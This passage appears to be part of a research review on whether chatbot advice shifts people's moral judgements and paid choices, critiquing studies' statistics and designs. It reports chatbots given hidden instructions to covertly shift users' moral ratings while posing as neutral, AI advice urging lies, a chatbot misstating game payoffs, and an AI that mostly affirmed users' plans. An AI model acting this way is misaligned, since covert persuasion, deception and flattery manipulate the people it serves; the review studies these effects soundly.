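Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of moral wording. The political experiments changed the facts along with the values, and in the moral Turing test the wording varied with the verdict. Park and colleagues compared advisers that justified the same decision with different values, but they measured which adviser people chose, and the advisers' arguments also differed.

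A better experiment would give everyone the same verdict and the same facts. In the expenses case, every reply could begin: "Yes, report him. He claims about £60 a month for journeys he walked and dinners with his wife." The next sentence would differ by as little as possible:

| Version | Second part of the reply |
|---|---|
| Fairness | "Keeping quiet would be unfair to colleagues who claim only what they spent." |
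| Loyalty | "Keeping quiet would be disloyal to colleagues who claim only what they spent." |
| No stated value | "Your other colleagues claim only what they spent." |

Researchers would measure participants' values a few weeks before giving them the advice, so that the questionnaire didn't give away the study's purpose, and then assign the versions at random. If matching the advice to people's values matters, the loyalty version should work better than the fairness version among people who care more about loyalty, and worse among people who care more about fairness. Researchers would need to compare the two versions within each group, because people who care more about fairness may be more willing to report a colleague whatever advice they read.

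Other participants would receive matching versions of the opposite advice, for example that it would be unfair or disloyal to report a man who covered her shifts. A control group would receive no advice. Participants would also explain their decision in their own words and judge a new case, such as the neighbour's parking permit. Those answers would show whether they had adopted the value the advice appealed to as well as its conclusion.

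The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that matching the wording to people's values raised agreement with the advice from 55% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,500 people with matched wording and 1,500 with mismatched wording. That is more people than took part in Krügel and colleagues' first experiment. Giving each person several dilemmas would reduce the number of people needed and make the result less dependent on a single story about expenses.

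## Can talking with an AI change the moral principles people apply?

If the office worker follows a chatbot's advice about her colleague's expenses, she has changed her mind about one case. If she has changed a principle, her judgement should also change in cases the chatbot never mentioned, such as the neighbour's parking permit.

Two experiments from April 2026 tested whether talking with a chatbot changes people's moral principles. In each, people talked with a chatbot during a series of moral problems and judged the same problems again two weeks later. Their answers moved towards the chatbot's position and were still closer to it then than at the start. It is less clear whether their principles changed, because they may only have learned what to think about those problems. In one experiment, part of the movement would probably have happened without any persuasion.

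### Separating two inclinations

Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may feel strongly bound by the rule against killing, or may care less than most people about saving the larger number. Because the refusal fits both explanations, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which estimates deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. Conway and Gawronski (2013) first applied this method to moral judgement in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

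The method compares two versions of a dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) illustrates it with a car accident. A young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving would break a rule against harming people, but it would save two people instead of one. Researchers call this version incongruent because the rule and the outcomes favour different answers. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old woman was. Swerving would now break the rule and do more harm, so both considerations count against it.

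The calculation starts from R, the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in each version. It assumes that she decides by outcomes with probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the act because it is harmful with probability D, and otherwise she accepts it. This gives two equations:

- R(congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
- R(incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and rearranging the second gives D:

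- U = R(congruent) − R(incongruent)
- D = R(incongruent) / (1 − U)

Imagine that Anna rejects 90% of the harmful acts in congruent dilemmas and 50% in incongruent ones. Her utilitarian score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her deontological score is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. The table compares her with three other invented people.

| Person | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
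| Anna | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Carla, who rejects every act | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dev, who always follows the outcomes | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | None |

Anna and Ben accept the same share of sacrifices in the incongruent dilemmas, so a simple count of utilitarian answers would give them the same score. Ben scores lower on both inclinations because he also accepts more acts that break the rule and make things worse.

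Dev decided by outcomes every time, so his answers don't show how he would decide otherwise. He has no deontological score because the formula would divide zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one person like him from their first study and four from their second. People who had just talked with a utilitarian chatbot were probably the most likely to answer this way, so excluding them may have made the chatbot's effect look slightly smaller than it was.

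The deontological score is also unstable for people who are nearly as consistent as Dev. Someone who rejects all ten congruent acts and one of the ten incongruent acts has a D of 1.00. If she accepts one congruent act, her D falls to 0.50.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that distracting people with a mental task lowered their utilitarian scores but not their deontological ones, while encouraging empathy raised only the deontological scores. Ludwig and colleagues are less certain what the deontological score means. It may reflect an emotional aversion to causing harm, explicit thought about moral rules, or both. Neither score implies that a person holds a moral theory. Carla could be devoted to the rule against harm or simply prefer to answer "no".

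### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that used deontological principles in its replies and one that used utilitarian principles. In the first study, 124 people judged ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Of the 160 people who started, 34 did not complete all three sessions.

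The conversations were much longer than the few sentences of advice that people read in most other experiments. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, or two to three for each dilemma.

| Inclination and chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological inclination, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
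| Utilitarian inclination, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian inclination, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These figures are evidently standardised U and D scores rather than the raw scores from the formulas, because they average zero across the two groups and three sessions. Each unit is therefore one standard deviation. The table shows that the shifts were large compared with the usual spread of scores, but not how many of the 20 answers changed.

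Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued from and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the groups had about 60 people each, the true differences at that point could plausibly range from 0.2 to 0.9 for deontological inclination and from 0.4 to 1.1 for utilitarian inclination. Even the low ends of these ranges would be notable two weeks after a single session.

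Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian influence lasts better than deontological influence, because only the deontological shift faded by a statistically significant amount. But the two shifts faded by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, and the fact that only one result was significant doesn't show that they differ from each other.

This study had no control group, but the inclination that each chatbot did not argue from stayed steady, which suggests that repetition alone had little effect. The second study, which had a control group, supports this.

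The utilitarian chatbot influenced people's moral judgements, whereas Wolff's utilitarian advice hardly changed people's choices. The different scoring methods probably don't explain the difference. If utilitarian inclination rises while deontological inclination stays level, the second equation implies that people reject fewer sacrifices. So the utilitarian chatbot seems to have made people more willing to harm one person to save others. Unlike Wolff's adviser, it kept to one principle and discussed each case at length, and either could explain its greater influence.

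### A principle or twenty answers

Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting shift as internalisation, meaning people adopted the chatbot's arguments as their own. Memory is a simpler explanation. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas and then faced the same 20 again. Someone who remembered deciding that it was right to swerve into the old woman could repeat that answer two weeks later without judging any other case differently.

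The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit the effect of memory, and cite studies of persuasion by fiction and advertising that used similar gaps. But their own participants had more reason to remember, because by the last session they had already read each story twice, discussed it and committed themselves to a judgement. The partial fading of the effect doesn't show whether participants were remembering their earlier verdicts or had changed their convictions, since people gradually forget verdicts and can also gradually lose a conviction.

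*Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis on AI dialogue and attitudes to complex public issues, offers a little indirect evidence. People who remembered their conversation with the AI vividly tended to change their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This suggests that people can keep an opinion after forgetting the details of the argument for it. Lyu and colleagues' participants may still have remembered their verdicts, which are easier to recall than arguments.

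The researchers could have tested this by having people discuss only half of the dilemmas and then judge all of them. Memory for particular verdicts could not easily explain a shift in judgements on the undiscussed half. For the office worker, the same test would mean discussing the padded expenses with a chatbot and judging the parking permit some weeks later.

### From dilemmas to public policy

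In their second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the conversations affected judgements on other subjects. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, such as abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

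In the second study, the chatbots again changed people's answers to the dilemmas, repeating the main immediate result of the first. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77), and those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot had a stronger utilitarian one (*d* = 0.67), so both chatbots contributed to the result. The deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian inclination considerably (*d* = −0.75), which it had not detectably done in the first study.

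The policy results are harder to interpret because they come from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the proposed path had two steps:

1. The deontological chatbot raises a person's deontological inclination.
2. The stronger deontological inclination makes her less favourable to a new policy.

The indirect effect is the chatbot's effect on deontological inclination multiplied by the change in agreement associated with each unit of that inclination. For abortion freedom, the chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.63 relative to the control group, and the indirect effect on agreement was −0.52 points. This implies that agreement was roughly 0.8 points lower for each extra unit of deontological inclination.

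The deontological chatbot's indirect effects were negative for every policy. They were statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and for voting intentions on all 11, though several were only barely so. The estimates for agreement ranged from −0.20 for the death penalty to −0.52 for abortion freedom. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who judge a policy by its consequences can still disagree about what those consequences will be.

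The researchers conclude that the deontological chatbot led people to reject the new policies. That conclusion requires a total effect, which is a difference in support between people who talked to the chatbot and people who did not. The article's main results give the indirect effects but not the total effects, and an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is zero. Suppose average agreement with abortion freedom was 5.0 in both groups. The analysis could still produce an indirect effect of −0.52 through deontological inclination, offset by +0.52 through everything else.

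The second step of the path also rests on a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's deontological inclinations. A person with a strict religious upbringing may refuse to harm anybody in the dilemmas and may also oppose abortion. A chatbot could lead someone without that upbringing to answer the dilemmas the same way without affecting their view of abortion.

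Lyu and colleagues had expected deontological inclination to make people wary of endorsing a change that might violate a moral value. Every policy was new, so people could always avoid responsibility by saying no. But as Carla's case shows, refusing every harmful act also gives the highest possible deontological score. The two measures may therefore be related partly because some people are readier than others to reject whatever a question proposes, which could also explain why the results all point in the same direction. Reversing some policies would help test this, for example by asking people in a state with the death penalty whether to abolish it.

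The study is a promising test of wider influence, but its answer is incomplete. If average support for the policies did fall in the deontological group, conversations that never mentioned public policy would have changed people's views on it, and the researchers' warning about covert moral engineering would be better supported. Even then, the result would not show that the effect lasts, because people rated the policies in the same session as the conversations.

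### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The other experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used scenarios of more familiar wrongdoing instead of life-and-death dilemmas. The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly in their early twenties, at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The other 53 considered eight scenarios, including a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance, a teacher who hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, and a man who loudly tells his wife that her cooking tastes awful. Participants rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved, on scales from 1 to 9.

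After each pair of ratings they spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and read its replies on a screen. In four of the eight rounds they discussed the scenario with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating of its immorality. The instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal what it was trying to do. Its direction depended on the participant's first rating:

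- If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by stressing foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a person's role.
- If the rating was above 5, it tried to lower it by stressing motives, pressure from the situation and ways of putting things right.
- If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

In the other four rounds, the control chatbot discussed a neutral subject, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the scenario again after each chat, and 47 of them rated all eight scenarios again about two weeks later.

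| Chatbot's aim | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later | Reported *d*, after the chat and two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 and 2.27 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83 and 1.05 |
| None, neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | |

The effect sizes make the change look larger than the ratings do. The chatbot made people more lenient by half a point on a nine-point scale, yet the reported *d* of 0.83 would count as large. Cohen's *d* is larger when ratings are less spread out, and this design made the first ratings unusually similar because every scenario in the lenient row had to start at 5 or above. Ratings were more spread out afterwards.

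The choice of spread matters most for the claim that the effect grew. The stricter shift rose from 1.25 points after the chat to 1.48 points two weeks later, but *d* is about 0.95 both times if we divide each shift by the combined spread of the first and later ratings. The paper's abstract gives the highest value for the later effect as 2.07, but its results section gives 2.27.

The effect on punishment was weaker. When the chatbot pushed for stricter judgement, recommended punishment rose from 3.23 to 3.94 after the chat and 4.25 two weeks later, but only the two-week figure differed significantly from the starting one. When it pushed for leniency, punishment fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then 6.23, changes small enough to be due to chance. A measure combining both directions showed a modest effect straight after the chats but none two weeks later.

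The researchers point out that the hidden instructions targeted immorality, not punishment. They also cite work that treats punishment as a separate response, and someone can consistently think the teacher did wrong without wanting him punished. Still, if the conversations had changed people's basic moral values, as the paper's title suggests, we might expect a clearer effect on the punishments they recommended. The weak result fits better with a narrower change in the one rating the chatbot was instructed to change.

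It is also uncertain how aware participants were of the persuasion. The researchers inferred that participants were unaware of it because participants rated the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it as much as one that chats about cats. Asking participants directly at the end what each chatbot was trying to do would have provided better evidence.

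### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean could explain some of the change without any persuasion. When people answer the same question twice, those whose first answer was unusually high or low tend to give a second answer closer to the average. Similarly, patients often see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst, so many improve afterwards even if the treatment does nothing.

Someone's rating of the manager might vary from day to day. If she is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7, her average rating is 5. The table shows what happens if the chatbot has no effect on her.

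| First rating | What the chatbot tries to do | Average second rating | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Raise it | 5 | 2 points stricter |
| 7 | Lower it | 5 | 2 points more lenient |

The chatbot appears to have persuaded the participant in both directions, although her answers only varied around her usual view. The Hong Kong design makes this mistake easy because the first rating determined which way the chatbot tried to persuade people. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is more noticeable when researchers select cases by their first measurement and when measurements are less precise.

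Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can look convincingly like conformity. Their experiment imitated studies in which people rate faces, see how a group rated them and later rate them again. Thirteen students rated 280 faces but never saw any group ratings. A computer made up a group rating for each face, usually above a student's rating if it was low and below it if it was high. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved towards the made-up ones. The standard analysis counted this as strong evidence of conformity, but the effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the first ratings into account.

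Such findings can still reflect real social influence. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar experiment with 54 women and showed the group's ratings to only half of them. Both halves moved towards the group's ratings, but the women who saw those ratings moved further, so regression to the mean produced part of the apparent conformity and social influence produced the rest.

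The control chats in Hong Kong should allow a similar separation, but the main analyses compared scenarios with high first ratings, or scenarios with low ones, with all the control scenarios together. Among the control scenarios, falls from high ratings and rises from low ratings largely cancel out, so the average barely moves even if regression to the mean is taking place. The overall persuasion score has the same weakness, because it counts both a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one as successful persuasion, but in the control condition the two offset each other.

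A supplementary analysis accounted for regression to the mean by separating control scenarios first rated above 5 from those first rated below 5. Immediately after the chats, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change moved significantly more than the matching control ratings (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole immediate effect, although the leniency result was barely significant and the strictness result came from only 23 people.

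Even these matched controls don't rule out the possibility that any careful discussion of the scenario would have made people's judgements more moderate. Participants discussed the scenario for five minutes with the persuasive chatbot, but talked about something unrelated with the control chatbot. Because the persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, such moderation would look just like persuasion. Assigning the direction of persuasion at random would have solved both this problem and regression to the mean, since half of the people with high ratings would then have heard arguments for going higher still.

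### What happened after the conversations

The Hong Kong researchers report that the chatbot's effect persisted and even grew over two weeks, but the control ratings weaken this claim. Among control scenarios that started above 5, ratings fell significantly between the second and third rating sessions (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued for leniency. Regression to the mean may have appeared only then because people who rate a scenario twice within a few minutes can remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas many would have forgotten it two weeks later.

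The researchers drew reassurance from the fact that ratings in the lenient condition did not fall significantly over the same period. But the same drift presumably affected those ratings too. An invented example shows what that could mean:

| Change since the first rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Matching control scenarios | 0 | −0.4 |
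| Difference due to the chatbot | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The ratings in the first row keep falling, which looks like a growing effect, but the difference the chatbot made shrinks. The real results had this pattern for leniency. Control ratings fell significantly more than persuaded ratings between the second and third sessions, so the gap between them narrowed. The comparison for strictness included too few people to tell whether the same pattern occurred.

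Some effect may well have remained after two weeks, but the researchers tested the first and second intervals separately, not the whole period. To find out how much remained, they would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in matching control scenarios.

Researchers have suggested that persuasion by AI may outlast ordinary social influence, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. In that research, however, people learned the group's opinion without having a conversation. A fair comparison would have a human argue for the same positions as the AI for five minutes.

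Lyu and colleagues' first study gives stronger evidence that an effect can last for two weeks. They assigned the chatbots at random, regardless of people's first answers, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups alike and can't easily explain the difference between them. The study's remaining weakness is that people may have remembered their earlier answers. No other team seems to have repeated either experiment yet.

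Neither experiment followed people for longer than about two weeks. *Durable attitude change using active processing* measured attitudes up to 18 weeks after conversations with an AI. Every style of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had an effect. When all the groups were combined, however, some change remained at 18 weeks. If moral judgements follow a similar course, a test after two weeks could miss much of the fading.

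## Does AI moral advice change what people do?

AI advice can change people's actions as well as their moral judgements. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where the adviser argued for lying or for putting oneself first. When researchers gave a chatbot no side to argue for, people who talked to it donated about as much to charity as people who talked to nobody.

Judgements are weak evidence about behaviour because people give up nothing by making them. Lyu and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote for various policies, but people also give up almost nothing by stating an intention. The office worker can easily agree that she ought to report her colleague, but filing the report might end a friendship. Economists attach a financial cost to moral choices by paying participants according to what they choose.

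### Advice to lie about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues used a standard test of honesty in which participants roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported is worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten is paid. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

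The researchers first recruited 367 people to write advice for these participants. Some writers stood to earn a bonus if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on these texts and had it generate new advice of both kinds. In the main experiment, 1,817 people read one piece of advice or none before reporting their roll. These are the results for people who did not know for certain who had written their advice:

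| Advice | Average report, AI advice | Average report, human advice | Reported a six, AI advice | Reported a six, human advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 | 22% | 19% |
| Report a high number | 4.59 | 4.58 | 32% | 39% |

Without advice, people reported 3.98 on average, 0.48 points higher than we would expect from honest reports, and 21% reported a six, compared with an expected 17%. This suggests that some people lied even without advice. After the AI's dishonest advice, the average was 1.09 points too high, more than double the excess without advice. Human advice had much the same effect, and readers could not tell the two apart, with 49.9% guessing the source correctly.

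Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to support Leib and colleagues' conclusion that the advice failed. The AI's advice to be honest could plausibly have lowered the average report by as much as 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the lying.

Dishonest advice led people to claim only about 30p more on average, with a one-in-ten chance of receiving it. People may have thought such a small lie harmless, and they might be harder to corrupt if a lie took a large sum from somebody they knew. GPT-J was also far weaker than today's chatbots, which may argue more persuasively or refuse to recommend lying.

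### Does it help to know about the adviser?

Policymakers often propose requiring AI systems to identify themselves, and the European Union's AI Act requires this of chatbots. The rule would protect people from bad advice only if they were more cautious with advice they knew came from an AI. In the die-roll experiment, people who knew that an AI had written their dishonest advice reported an average roll of 4.61, compared with 4.59 for those who were unsure whether an AI had written it.

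This was a weak test of disclosure, however. The researchers had told the unsure group that there was a 50% chance that an algorithm had written the advice, whereas a real disclosure rule would inform people who might otherwise never have suspected it. The data are also compatible with disclosure reducing the effect of the advice by up to 40%.

Knowing what an adviser is trying to achieve might help more. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, examined this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Players earned points worth 10p each.

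| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 5, the other gets 5 | You get 1, the other gets 7 |
| You defect | You get 7, the other gets 1 | You get 2, the other gets 2 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers recruited 500 Americans. Some played without advice, and the others could first chat with GPT-4o for four minutes. They had instructed the chatbot to promote either cooperation or defection, and they told only some players about this. Their regression results imply these rates of cooperation:

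| Chatbot's instructions | Players who did not know | Players who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Promote cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promote defection | 54% | 26% |

Without a chatbot, 79% of players cooperated. Cooperation rates differed by 25 percentage points between the two kinds of chatbot when players did not know about the bias, and by 64 points when they did. Aharon and colleagues had expected players to ignore a chatbot they knew to be biased.

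This probably happened because the researchers also told the informed players that the other player had a chatbot with the same bias and knew about the bias. Someone who learns that both players are hearing arguments for defection has good reason to expect the other to defect, and players said they were more likely to cooperate if the other player would. The announcement could therefore have changed their choices even if they had ignored everything the chatbot wrote. This wouldn't apply to a private decision such as the office worker's, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing an adviser's bias is useless to her.

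Some players may also have cooperated because the chatbot misled them about the money. In one quoted exchange, it told a player that cooperating would maximise their earnings, although defecting always pays more. That player might have cooperated out of self-interest, without changing their moral views.

### Permission to be selfish

In both experiments, selfish advice had more influence than unselfish advice. Players who didn't know about the chatbot's bias cooperated much less than usual when it promoted defection, but no more than usual when it promoted cooperation. Wolff found a similar imbalance in imagined everyday dilemmas, where selfish advice from an AI changed about twice as many choices as altruistic advice.

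Leib and colleagues suggest that people can use advice to justify lying. Many people want the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and a recommendation to lie makes the two easier to reconcile. Someone who is already tempted needs only permission, and she learns nothing new from advice to be honest.

Participants' answers after the die roll partly support this. Those who had knowingly read dishonest advice from an AI or a human rated false reports as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale). They also thought false reports were more common (76 against 67). But participants gave these ratings after reporting their own roll, so those who had lied had a motive to call lying justifiable and common. Participants also didn't place most of the responsibility on the adviser. Their average rating was about 28 on a scale from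 0 (entirely my responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's).

The imbalance could also arise because advice to cooperate or be honest had less room to change behaviour than selfish advice did. Without advice, 79% of players cooperated, so advice could raise cooperation by at most 21 percentage points but lower it by up to 79. Similarly, the average die report could fall by only 0.48 points before everyone was honest, but could rise by about 2 points before everyone claimed a six. To find out whether selfish advice is more powerful, researchers would need a task in which about half of people behave selfishly without advice.

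Advice can also make people more generous. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, report that both human and AI advice increased prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, in three games played for money:

- In the stag hunt, two players each earn most if both take a risk on cooperating, but either can choose a smaller guaranteed payment. Human advice raised the probability of cooperating by 14%.
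- In the public goods game, players pay into a shared fund that grows by half and is then divided equally. Human advice raised contributions by 19%.
- In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. Human advice raised giving by 8%.

AI advice had a smaller effect than human advice. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it. The human advice referred more to social norms, while the AI's dealt more with risk and strategy, which may help explain the difference.

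Another possible explanation is that cooperative people tend to choose human advice, in which case they would cooperate more after reading it even if it had no influence on them. In one of the questionnaires for an earlier version of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), players chose whether to read advice from a chatbot or from a previous player. The stakes were again small, since 100 tokens were worth one dollar.

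The size of the effect may also depend on whether players can gain from being generous. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by cooperating too, so advice can increase cooperation by making each player more confident in the other. In the dictator game, players lose every token they give away, which makes it the purest test of generosity of the three games. The increase in giving there was modest.

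### Do other people accept the excuse?

Suppose the office worker keeps quiet about the expenses because a chatbot advised her to. When her manager finds out, will the advice count in her favour? In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested a similar question with real money.

Decision-makers chose between keeping £4 for themselves and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice from GPT-4 or from a person, which recommended one option or the other. The researchers then told 633 Americans what advice each decision-maker had received, who had written it and what the person had chosen. These evaluators could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and each point they spent cost the decision-maker three. The table shows how they treated people who had kept everything:

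| Advice the person had received | Points spent on punishment | Average cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.34 | 52p |
| None | 5.41 | 65p |
| Be generous | 6.12 | 73p |

Selfish advice therefore reduced people's punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it somewhat. If the office worker kept quiet, she could expect a little leniency if the chatbot had advised her to, and somewhat less sympathy if it had told her to report him.

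Advice from an AI excused people about as much as advice from a human. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.33 points on punishment when the advice came from an AI and 4.35 when it came from a person. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point. Evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but did not spend more points punishing them.

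The design may have exaggerated how much advice matters to onlookers. Every evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, and had to answer questions about the advice before each decision. A manager who hears about one case might pay much less attention to the advice. Evaluators also knew only which option the advice had recommended, not its wording. A chatbot's thoughtful argument for keeping quiet might excuse the office worker more than a careless one.

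### When the chatbot has no side to argue for

In the die-roll and prisoner's dilemma experiments, the researchers made the AI promote a particular choice. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that nobody has instructed to steer their behaviour in a particular direction. The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues came closer to this situation.

About 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Those assigned to an adviser first stated a non-binding preference, then discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant before making their real choice. The chatbot's instructions explained the lottery and told it to stay on topic, but did not favour keeping or donating the money. The human advisers received similar instructions.

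The three groups' average donations were all between about £26 and £30, even though participants found the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advisers' (*d* = 0.91) and of higher quality (*d* = 0.89). They also said that the AI had changed their minds slightly more. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

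| Comparison | Difference in average donation | Plausible range | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and no advice | £4.60 lower with AI | £10 lower to £1 higher | 2.4 |
| AI and human | £2.50 lower with AI | £8 lower to £3 higher | 5.2 |
| Human and no advice | £2.10 lower with human | £8 lower to £4 higher | 5.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. To help tell these apart, Maier and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor of 5.9 means the results were 5.9 times as likely if human advice made no difference as under a particular alternative hypothesis. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 86% confident that there was no difference. For AI advice compared with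 no advice, the figure is only about 70%.

These numbers depend on which alternative the hypothesis of no difference is compared with. Maier and colleagues used a standard one, which treats the true effect as equally likely to be larger or smaller than a *d* of about 0.7. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to change donations that much. If the alternative predicted small effects, the same data would support no difference less strongly. Talking to the AI is therefore unlikely to have made people much more generous, but it could have reduced donations by several pounds.

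The AI's recommendations help to explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. But in conversation, it named an amount 64% of the time, and those suggestions averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. If the AI had argued for giving everything away, it might have raised donations or just annoyed people, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

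Maier and colleagues think the model moved towards the views of the person it was talking to. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly approves of people's plans gives them little reason to change. Participants' first preferences accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations.

The average donation can also stay the same when individual donations change in opposite directions. If one person plans to give £10 and another £60, and the chatbot persuades each to give £35, both donations change by £25 but the average is still £35. The strong link between first and final donations suggests that such large changes were uncommon, though smaller ones could still have cancelled out.

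Only people with an adviser stated an initial preference, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds, so the group without advice is an imperfect comparison.

Live conversation doesn't seem to explain the lack of effect, since Aharon and colleagues also used a live chatbot and changed people's choices considerably. Their chatbot had instructions to promote one option, which is probably the more important difference. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so a direct test would give the same chatbot different instructions in the same task. Each person deciding about the £97 would talk to a chatbot that was neutral, told to encourage giving, or told to encourage keeping the money.

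### Imagined and real consequences

Decisions made in a realistic study may still have no real consequences. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets spent three months working on simulated command tasks with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, for a total of about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, for a total of about 4 million.

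After giving a first answer, each cadet read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion who changed was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41 cadets) and the human (10 of 21), but the sample was too small to rule out a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again. About two-thirds of all the cadets finished with their original answer. Another 19 finished more protective of civilians than they had started, and one finished less protective.

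This reversal might mean that advice has only a brief effect, or that cadets will follow whatever they read last. It might also mean that the second recommendation was easier to accept because most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so the study can't separate these explanations. It also had no group that answered three times without advice. Although the cadets had a real working relationship with the adviser, their choices were hypothetical, like answers to the trolley problem.

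AI advice also influences choices when money is at stake, not just hypothetical ones that people might treat carelessly. In the paid experiments, the AI's dishonest advice raised the share of people reporting a six by 12 points, and the chatbot that secretly promoted defection lowered cooperation by 25 points. In Wolff's imagined everyday dilemmas, egoistic AI advice changed choices by about 13 points. The tasks are too different to compare these effects exactly.

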